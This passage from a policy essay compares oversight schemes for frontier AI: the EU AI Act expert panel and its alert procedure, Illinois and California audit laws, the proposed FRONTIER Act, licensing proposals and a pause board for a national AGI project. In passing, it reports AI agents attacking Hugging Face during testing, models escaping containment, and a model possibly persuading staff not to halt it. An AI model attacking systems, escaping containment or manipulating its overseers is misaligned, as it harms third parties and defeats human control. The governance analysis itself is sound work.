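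The Commission also influences the panel in other ways. It appoints the chair and vice-chair after the members vote on whom to recommend. The AI Office and the Commission's research service jointly provide the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission can dismiss members for breaching the rules on independence or confidentiality. It can't dismiss them for unwelcome advice, but it can decline to renew their terms. As with the American nuclear committee, this influence is less worrying than a company's power over its own reviewers, but an agency that is short of staff or under political pressure might still prefer a panel that raises few concerns.

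### The qualified alert

Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. It can also send one if it suspects that a model belongs in the Act's most demanding category, models with systemic risk, but has not been placed there. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. The Commission can also add models that were trained with less computation but have a comparable impact, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). A company whose model is in this category must assess and reduce the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

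An alert needs little paperwork. The text on ai-act-law.eu requires a contact at the company, a description of the facts, the panel's reasons and anything else the panel considers relevant. Getting the votes is harder, because the regulation requires a majority of all the panel's members (31 of 60), not just of those who vote.

The alert goes to the AI Office through a secure online channel. The AI Office has two weeks to evaluate it and decide whether to act or close the alert. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, a committee of representatives from the member states. The Commission then has three powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act.

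The Commission can request documents and information, and it can evaluate the model using its own staff or outside experts, who may include panel members. Under the Act, a qualified alert is a reason for an evaluation, so the Commission need not wait for the company's documents. It can also require the company to follow the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A company that refuses any of this can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion, more than a thousand times the limit per violation under California's law.

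| Step | Who acts | Duty or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Send an alert | At least 31 panel members | Choice |
| Include the facts, the reasons and a contact at the company | Panel | Duty |
| Decide within two weeks of receiving the complete alert | AI Office | Duty |
| Act on the alert or close it | AI Office | Choice |
| Inform the AI Board before acting | AI Office | Duty |
| Appoint three panel members to advise on the measures | Secretariat | Duty, if the AI Office acts |
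| Request information or evaluate the model | Commission | Choice |
| Supply the information or give access to the model | Company | Duty, backed by fines |
| Require safeguards or restrict the model's sale | Commission | Choice |
| Comply with the measure | Company | Duty, backed by fines |

The panel can therefore force the AI Office to make a decision but has little influence over what it decides. The regulation also doesn't require the AI Office to explain why it has closed an alert. This is odd, because the AI Office must give the panel reasons when it turns down a request for information. Alerts are the panel's most serious warning, yet they have no equivalent of the British nuclear rule on rejected advice.

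### An alert from start to finish

Suppose a company releases a new model on 1 March. By 8 March, a panel member testing it at her university has found that, with some prompting, it can break into the software that runs hospital equipment. The company had stated in its safety report that the model couldn't do this. The first danger is that nobody follows up on her finding, because she has lectures to give and isn't being paid to investigate.

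She would like to see the company's unpublished test results. Only a rapporteur, a member the Commission has put in charge of a task, can request them, so she would have to be appointed as one. A third of the panel would have to authorise the request, and she would have to show that she couldn't do the task without the information. The AI Office would take up to two weeks to decide, and the company would need time to reply. Only she and up to two contributors could then read the documents. At least 28 of the 31 members needed to pass an alert would have to trust their colleagues' account of the evidence.

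She decides to proceed without the documents, which the law allows because it requires only a reason to suspect a risk. On 15 March she circulates a draft, and the vote closes a week later. The alert would fail if 29 members voted in favour, 5 voted against and 26 did not reply. The panel's rules of procedure could reduce this danger, since the regulation allows for a "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing. However, the regulation leaves unclear whether the panel could use one for an alert.

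Suppose 35 members vote in favour and the alert reaches the AI Office on 22 March. A week later the AI Office asks for the full record of her tests. The two-week limit starts only when the alert is complete, so when she sends the record on 5 April, the deadline becomes 19 April. The regulation does not limit how many times the AI Office can ask for more information. On 19 April it could also close the alert, and the public might never know that the panel had sent one.

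If the AI Office goes ahead, it might give the company three weeks to answer questions. By 10 May the company has replied that it has updated the model and the old results no longer apply. The AI Office consults the AI Board and begins an evaluation. A newer regulation governs this stage, and took effect on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's decision must specify how and by when the company has to provide access, and the Commission can also set minimum connection speeds so that the access is fast enough to use. The law firm CMS noted that the draft allowed the Commission to demand source code, hosting infrastructure and the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

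With two weeks to arrange access and six for testing, the evaluation ends in early July. If it raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can talk to the company first and make any promises the company offers legally binding, which may be the quickest fix. It would probably restrict or withdraw the model only if this failed. The company could challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but a lawsuit does not by itself suspend it.

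The whole process has taken more than four months, and hospitals have been exposed throughout. Only the two-week limits come from the law, so real cases could be faster or much slower. The Act's wording appears to let the Commission restrict a model without evaluating it, because it requires an evaluation only before orders to reduce a risk. In an emergency this could save months, but the Commission would have to persuade a court that such a drastic step was proportionate when nobody had tested the model properly.

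### The panel's first six months

The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, almost nine months after applications closed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July. The panel couldn't have sent a qualified alert about the attack then, because Article 90 and the Commission's enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August. Since that date, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Full enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 begins in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

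Europe seemed slow to react to the attack. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a European association of small technology companies that called the official response "silence". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

The panel held a special meeting on 9 October, nearly three months after the attack, to discuss loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. Its members then contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether each case had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's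 *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

That second regular meeting, on 23 November, was also the first that members could attend in person. The AI Office briefed them on its first enforcement actions and invited them to suggest topics. They spent the afternoon defining the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Earlier that month, the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, had met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum, which represents industry and civil society.

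The public record up to December 2026 contains no qualified alert or formal opinion from the panel. The panel may still have sent an alert, because the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, but does not mention alerts. The Commission could reasonably decide either way on whether an alert counts as an opinion. But the panel was defining its tasks in late November, so it had probably not yet reached a majority vote on a dangerous model.

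The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic show that the Commission can use its powers without an alert. When a scandal is already widely reported, the panel's help with the questions is more useful than a formal warning. An alert would matter more if the experts noticed something that the AI Office had missed or was reluctant to pursue. Nobody has yet seen how the AI Office would respond to such an alert.

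### Too little time and information

Sixty part-time experts can know more between them than the staff any agency could afford to employ, but they can't watch every model. A professor who gives the panel a day a month will notice a problem only if it is already visible or falls within her own research. The regulation partly allows for this by assigning each task to as few as three people, which works for requests from the AI Office. For unrequested warnings, the Commission could fund some days for members to use as they choose. This would cost little, and members would no longer be financially worse off for taking the initiative.

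The panel also depends on the Commission for information. Its members do not work inside the companies and cannot make binding demands of them. They can partly work around this through hearings with outsiders. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing, and the Commission must publish the hearing's conclusions. Evaluators, security researchers and former employees could give evidence there. However, a current employee is more likely to use the AI Office's confidential whistleblower tool, and the regulation has no provision for passing those reports to the panel.

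The Commission doesn't have all the information either. The Future Society and two other groups complained in an open letter that the Act's strictest duties depend on what companies report about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they asked the EU to become better able to check such claims, including how much computing power a company has used. American audit laws are meant to fill this kind of gap. The groups also wanted the Commission to follow its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The panel could help check companies' claims, since it already includes professional model testers, but it can't make up for the AI Office's lack of staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was already facing criticism within Europe in October over the pace and resourcing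 of enforcement.

### Why the experts only warn

There are good reasons not to let the panel stop a model itself, though that would be a simple answer to these complaints. Ordering a product off the market affects the company's legal rights and everyone who relies on the product, and someone has to weigh those interests against the danger. As in the collider debate, scientists have no special authority to do that. A company can also challenge the Commission in court, and the European Parliament can question it.

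Separating the two jobs should also make the experts' warnings more useful. If 31 votes could ban a model, members would want something close to proof before voting, and companies would lobby and sue them. Because an alert leads only to an investigation, members can send one on a reasonable suspicion. A false alarm takes two weeks of the AI Office's time and creates some paperwork for the company, while a warning that comes too late could lead to much greater harm.

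This argument works only if the AI Office takes the warnings seriously, and it may have reasons not to. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. If the Commission fears a trade war, it might close an alert about an American model and say the evidence is too weak. It could still do this if it had to give the panel written reasons and publish them once any security problem was fixed, but the experts could then tell the public whether the reasons were good. At present, members who made confidential details public would break the declaration they had signed, and the Commission could dismiss them.

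### No permission needed

Companies don't need the EU's permission to train a general-purpose model or put it on the market, so these models are not licensed projects and there is no set stage at which a company must wait for the panel's opinion. Unlike the American nuclear committee, the panel will often not see a model until its public release.

Requiring approval before release would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, and the AI Office would need many more evaluators than it could find. The Act's approach is cheaper and suits risks that build up slowly, such as manipulation, because the Commission can correct them after release. It works much less well for a model whose weights anyone can download, since a recall can't retrieve the copies.

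The Hugging Face attack raises another problem for this approach because it happened during internal testing. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But it also requires companies to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which gives the Commission an argument for asking what happens inside their laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic may well answer such questions voluntarily. If a company refused because the model had never been on sale, a court might have to decide whether the panel's warning could lead to any action.

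## Licence, certificate and audit schemes for frontier AI

Unlike the European Union's rules, a licensing scheme would require an AI developer to wait for permission from a public authority, which could refuse it, limit it to vetted customers or later withdraw it. A review board attached to the authority could find that the developer had not yet shown a model to be safe, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

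A certificate has a similar effect only if a developer loses something without it, such as customers, insurance or protection from lawsuits. An audit has less effect because it produces a report, and the consequences depend on who reads it. The American state laws of 2026 deal with audits and auditors, and none requires a developer to get a model approved before release.

### An annual audit in Illinois

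The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only American AI law to require an outside audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some companies to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the company has published a safety framework covering the required topics and follows it. The Act sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company with a weak framework could pass the audit.

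The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. This may be the most useful part of the audit. For example, an auditor could ask what OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee knew before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor. The company must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, without redactions, but may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

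The company receives the report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act. If officials ask to see the report, the company may still redact it to protect trade secrets or security, so they may never read the most important passages.

An auditor who finds a problem can recommend changes but not order them, and nobody can halt a model because of a bad audit. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

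From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act gives the agency no power to reject it on safety grounds. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which over a year is less than 0.001% of revenue for a company with an annual revenue of $40 billion.

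A company could train, release and replace a model between two periodic audits. The state receives more frequent reports, but the companies write them themselves. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours and send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify.

### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about the people who review AI systems. Neither law requires developers to give these reviewers access.

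California's AB 1405 (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Accountancy firms can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the bill's, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them.

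AB 1405 bars registered auditors from auditing their own work and from using staff who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company on what is being audited. Auditors must also describe any gaps in their evidence or access, which would make it harder for a company to pass off a shallow audit as thorough. However, the audit report goes to the company, and the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

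An earlier draft banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore give a company a favourable report and start negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must decide by 2028 how auditors can qualify and how it can suspend or remove them. Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and explain which tests they would use. A verification organisation may charge the companies it assesses market rates. After the first year, it must report annually on its methods and on changes to its funding.

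The law states that no company has to hire one of these organisations to develop or operate AI in California. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version included a state commission that would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety, but the enacted version has no such commission.

Neither Californian law therefore provides continuing review, or even periodic checks, of frontier developers. The laws might still be worth having, because if California later made audits compulsory, it would already have a list of auditors and a way to remove bad ones.

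### The federal bill and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act would come much closer to standing review, but it binds nobody unless it becomes law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) came out of a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Cybersecurity Dive, that draft would have required a licensed verifier for every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The *FRONTIER Act* limits this requirement to "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years. Smaller frontier developers that have spent $1 billion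 would need only an annual compliance audit, much as in Illinois.

A very large developer would hire a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would continuously assess the developer's safety, including its internal use of models, and would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturned an earlier conclusion.

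Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it would do about the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The Under Secretary would also receive this judgement. This procedure is a stricter version of the British nuclear rule on rejected advice, because the reviewer could answer the company's reasons.

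The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that if the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The verifier couldn't stop anything itself, but the Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only if the Secretary made a new finding of danger. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

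These are serious powers, but the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas under a licence the applicant has to justify the project. The danger must also be imminent. A verifier could report that a company's monitoring had been failing for months, but might struggle to show that disaster was close.

The bill's standard is also awkward. A company's safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. This would at least require someone to make the comparison that Richard Posner found missing at Brookhaven, but the developer would hire a technical firm to make it, and that firm would have no more public authority than the collider's physicists had.

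If enacted, the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit and transparency rules on frontier developers. Trahan's office cites Illinois's SB 315 as an example of such a law. The Californian laws might survive in part because they place duties on auditors.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Courts cannot enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

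The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI linked its embedded assessments to it. It may also gain a little legal force in Illinois, which will be able to fine large developers for materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company might be liable there for falsely claiming to keep its promises under the accord, but it would not be liable for openly abandoning them.

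### Proposals for a gatekeeper

In 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for AI based on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reports that AI companies would provide most of the funding and independent experts would dominate the board. Companies would at first submit their most powerful models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of deception and of cyber, biological and nuclear dangers. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before anyone could sell it in the United States, wherever its developer was based.

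The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the risks grew. This addresses the worry about companies racing each other better than a board inside one company can, because no company would have to stop alone. But competitors who agree to limit their output usually risk breaking antitrust law, so the body would probably need legal authority from Congress to call a pause. It would need that authority anyway to bind a company that had left the scheme.

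ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, wants a public regulator instead. Commissioners from both parties would run it, and industry fees could fund it. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that developers need a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. To get one, a developer would have to explain how it would control the risks and shut the system down. Anyone who built an application on a licensed model would need a separate licence, which would be approved automatically if the application closely resembled an existing one.

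Data centres able to perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would also need a licence. A data centre at that limit would take 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to train a model at the 10²⁵-operation threshold. The regulator would therefore know about every site that could secretly train such a model faster on its own, although a developer might try to spread the work over several smaller sites.

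ControlAI proposes an AI Security Board of experts that would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. A Scientific Advisory Group from leading universities would advise it. The board would have the clearest authority to order a stop of any body in these schemes. ControlAI also wants to prohibit any AI that surpasses people in general tasks or improves other AI systems. Taken literally, the second ban could apply to a programmer who asks a chatbot to fix training code, so the board would spend much of its time interpreting the bans.

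In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes that the government license private organisations to set standards and certify developers who choose to take part. In return, certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

The first version of California's SB 813 was similar. According to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Lawmakers dropped this, and under the enacted law an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it.

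Liability protection gives companies a reason to accept review voluntarily, but it also removes one of their reasons for caution, the fear of paying damages. The exchange makes people safer only if the certifier's standards prevent more harm than that fear would have.

### Approval in stages

If reviewers decide only once, just before release, the developer has already spent most of the money and may already be using the model internally. With staged approval, the developer would need permission at several points, for example before training starts, after a set amount of computation, before staff use the model, and before release. Justice Douglas's objection in the Fermi case would then be somewhat weaker, because reviewers could refuse permission before the developer had spent much money.

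A proposal for American federal oversight, reproduced in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), would create a limited licensing scheme. Developers would notify a federal body before training a frontier model and would need a licence before releasing it. Licences would be tiered by risk, so a low-risk model could be released for anyone to download, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers. But the body would consider only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, and it couldn't refuse permission to train.

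The main drawback of more stages is idle time. With four two-week reviews, one per stage, a project would lose eight weeks. Developers could avoid much of this delay by continuing to train while reviewers examined the last saved copy of the model, and stopping only if they reached the next stage before the review was complete. Each review would also go faster if a standing board already knew the model.

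Stages based on computation would also miss some dangers. A model can become more capable after training if someone connects it to better tools, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did their damage in a test environment. A sensible scheme would therefore treat the first use of autonomous agents as a separate stage.

The table compares the schemes, apart from the White House accord.

| Scheme | Who reviews | How often | After a bad finding |
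|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | An auditor the developer hires | Yearly from 2028 | A redacted public report, and a fine if the developer broke the rules |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws) | Designated or registered auditors | Only if a developer chooses or another law requires it | A report to the developer |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A licensed verifier the developer hires | Continuously, with reports at least every six months | A formal reply from the developer, and an emergency order if disaster is imminent |
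| Hassabis | One industry-funded body | Before each release | Nothing binding at first, later no sale in the US |
| ControlAI | A public regulator | Before, during and after development | No licence, or a shutdown |
| Ball | A private certifier the developer chooses | Periodically | Loss of the certificate and of liability protection |
| 2024 federal framework | A federal body | Before release, after notice of training | No licence, or a limited one |

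### When time runs out

Reviewers need a deadline, or they could block a model by doing nothing. But a deadline creates a problem if they haven't finished by then. In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's scheme, a company that had waited 30 days could presumably release its model even if testing was incomplete.

Suppose that a full test takes 600 days of expert work and the standards body has 60 testers. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the testers can do 1,260 days of work, enough for two models. If five companies submit models in the same month, the body needs 3,000 days of work. It can test two models and leave three untested, or give each of the five 42% of a full test. Either way, the same rule would be much weaker than in a quiet month.

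Lack of time has already limited testing on a small scale. SecureBio, for example, had only a few days to test GPT-6 Astra and had to narrow its tests to fit. A company that knew when testers were busy could also submit the model it had most doubts about then.

If a model had to pass before release, the shortage would cause delay instead. The same 60 testers would need 50 working days to test all five models, so the last company would wait about ten weeks. That is safer, but companies would press the body to shorten its tests, and they would press harder as the queue grew.

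The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire a verifier, starting a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If no suitable firm applied, the duty would never begin, and slow licensing by the department would delay it. Once one firm qualified, the one-year period would start for every very large developer, even if that firm could take on only one of them.

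More funding is the obvious way to increase review capacity. ControlAI points to the fees that drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration, and Illinois will divide its administrative costs among large developers. Fees based on the number and size of submissions would let a reviewer grow with its workload, although money can't quickly produce more experts. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract specialised tests while remaining responsible for the results, which would make better use of small firms like SecureBio.

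A better rule would also depend on whether the developer could undo the step under review. An American drug company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the FDA objects. This is tolerable because the first trials are small and the agency can suspend them. Similarly, a developer could go ahead with a limited release to vetted customers if the reviewers missed their deadline. But it should need their explicit approval to release model weights that anyone could download, because it could not recall the copies.

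Reviewers could abuse such a rule, so they should have to apply for a fixed extension and say which tests remain. When a developer goes ahead after a deadline, the reviewer should publish a list of what it didn't test. Otherwise customers may assume that the model passed the review.

### Certifiers who need customers

In Ball's scheme, the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law, the developer picks its own reviewer. Competition might make reviewers cheaper and better, and a developer that worried about its reputation might pay for a strict one. But a certificate that protects a developer from lawsuits is just as valuable when it comes from a lenient certifier. Leniency would harm members of the public, who are not the certifier's customers.

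Illinois and California both ban fees that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor who writes a harsh report may still lose the next year's contract.

Even if certifiers are honest, a developer could get an unsafe model certified by privately trying several of them, just as it could repeat a test and report only the best run. If each certifier would catch an unsafe model 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, approaching three instead of one raises the chance that at least one passes it from 20% to 49%. Requiring developers to disclose every certifier they have approached would remove most of this advantage.

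Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a strong reason to record the problems they find. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, and so could discover that it was too lenient without waiting for a catastrophe.

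The threat of revocation may be less credible in a small market. If only three firms were qualified and one of them reviewed two leading developers, revoking its licence would leave both without a verifier, so officials might prefer a quiet warning. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the market and on verifiers' independence from the industry, which should at least show whether the market was becoming too concentrated.

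Taking the choice of auditor away from developers seems the strongest remedy, and good evidence from another field supports it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited began to pollute less.

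Repeat checks might work less well for AI models, because their danger is far harder to measure twice than pollution is. Randomly assigning auditors would still remove their need to please the client. Because there are so few evaluators, an authority might have to assign them by rota, and would have to exclude any with a conflict of interest.

The single body Hassabis proposes would avoid the competition altogether, since a developer couldn't take its model elsewhere. But if that body were lenient, there would be no stricter one to embarrass it, and the companies it tested would be funding it.

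### Does licensing protect the leaders?

The main objection to licensing is that it protects the companies that already have licences. A large developer can afford lawyers, safety reports and months of waiting, while a new one may run out of money before it gets a licence. Established companies may also help write the tests. California's SB 813 requires the state to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The Next Web reports that Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have both called for mandatory checks, but both run companies that could afford to pass them.

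Most of these schemes therefore exempt small developers. Hassabis would leave out start-ups and academics, and the Illinois audit applies only above $500 million in revenue. If continuous verification cost $20 million a year, that would be 1.2% of revenue for a company just meeting the FRONTIER Act's threshold of about $1.7 billion a year, compared with 40% for an exempt start-up earning $50 million if it had to pay.

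This answers much of the objection but creates a gap, because a model's danger depends on its capabilities rather than its developer's revenue. A company that had spent $10 billion on research and sold nothing would escape the FRONTIER Act's continuous verification. The Under Secretary could also raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even though better methods may let a small company train a dangerous model with less computation. A lower revenue limit, with the fund paying for start-ups' reviews, would protect newcomers without ignoring the risk.

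Exemptions don't address the other half of the objection, that licensing would delay useful work by large companies. If a model could help researchers find a treatment sooner, some patients would die because of a two-month wait. Officials might give too little weight to such delays, because the public blames them for a disaster they allowed but rarely notices a benefit they postponed.

Tiered licences are the best reply to the objection that review delays a model's benefits. Medical researchers could start using a model under supervision while reviewers were still deciding whether to let everyone have it. This wouldn't help if the danger came from the training itself or from the company's own use of the model, and in those cases the delay would be a real drawback. Whether it was justified would depend on how likely the reviewers were to find something, and no licensing scheme for frontier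 AI has yet run long enough to estimate that.

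## A board for a single government-backed AGI project

A licensing authority deals with several competing developers, each with reason to resent a delay that helps the others. A single national project would remove that problem, at least within one country. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and proposes a review board with the legal power to stop the project. She takes no position on whether the government should or will take control.

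She defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of experts, defined it less strictly, as AI that reaches human performance "across a wide range of cognitive tasks". The board's powers would depend on how much computation a model had used, what the model could do and what the project wanted to do with it. The board therefore wouldn't have to decide whether a model had met either definition, which people could argue about for years.

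### Civilians with the power to refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians to lead the board because AGI, like nuclear energy, would have benefits and dangers far outside the military. Her precedent is the Interim Committee, which advised the President on nuclear energy in 1945. Four physicists advised that committee, but they were not full members and it was free to ignore them. She would instead give technical experts full membership and binding votes on the AGI board, since its main job would be to judge whether the evidence for a model's safety was sound.

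A closer model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. The President appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them. By law they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to one party. The department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but may reject them.

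Hastings-Woodhouse wants an act of Congress to give the AGI board more than this advisory power. A presidential order would be quicker, but a later one could abolish the board. The board would mainly decide whether the project could train a large model at a new level of computation, and whether staff could use a finished model for particular kinds of research. Members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as the contractors on site.

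The board would rule only on technical safety. Other officials would decide how to use AGI against an adversary, or whether to negotiate after a pause. This limits the power of a few unelected experts, but Hastings-Woodhouse admits that safety and strategy are hard to separate, because members who feared falling behind a rival might accept more risk without realising it.

### From routine reports to a pause

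Technical teams would report at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predefined list. They would also report each time "effective compute", computation adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI's policy was to run new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold, those rules would produce six, three and two reports respectively.

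The reports would go to the board, to named officials in the executive branch and to two teams inside the project. An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A risk monitoring team would only estimate the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating this team from the people who decide how to respond, because the pressure to build AGI quickly could distort its estimates.

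Reaching the lower of two risk thresholds would require a report, and reaching the higher one would require a pause until the project had effective safeguards. A wide gap between them should give the board time to act. For the higher threshold, Hastings-Woodhouse wants tests of whether an AI could cause mass harm, for example by guiding an amateur through the design and release of a biological weapon. Nobody has a complete set of such tests. If it became clear that researchers could not develop one in time, she would see that as a reason to pause.

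Any member of the technical staff could also start a pause by calling a point of contact, a senior colleague on a rota, who would order the halt without needing anyone else's approval. While on duty, this person would have no dealings with the model, so that it couldn't persuade them not to order a halt. Toyota has a similar rule in its factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production.

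A saboteur could abuse the power to pause work, and a nervous engineer could waste a lot of money with it. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require more senior approval for a longer pause, so one person could stop the work for only about an hour. She also considers letting staff only request a pause, with the audit or risk team reviewing each request. That would be cheaper, but too slow if a model could escape and do irreversible harm within minutes. She calls such a rapid escape speculative but doesn't think anyone has ruled it out.

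The President could also order an immediate halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis that the engineers knew nothing about. The data centres would have no connection to outside networks, so nobody could shut them down remotely, and the order would go through the same point of contact. Both kinds of pause would therefore depend on reaching one person, so the project would need a deputy on every shift.

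Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to give the board a safety case, including a plan for emergencies after staff began using the model. They would also need a safety case at each of these checkpoints:

- before the main training run, called pre-training;
- after it, before further training to refine the model;
- before anyone in the project used the model;
- before the model gained access to more systems, data or computing power.

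The board would decide how much risk was acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the American nuclear regulator's standard that a reactor design should lead to a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, but AI researchers have no reliable way to calculate such a figure. She expects that teams may be unable to write a convincing safety case for a much more capable model by the time they are able to train it, so she thinks pauses are likely. Pauses would be expensive, but if a project demanded proof of safety and never paused, it would probably have lowered its standard of proof.

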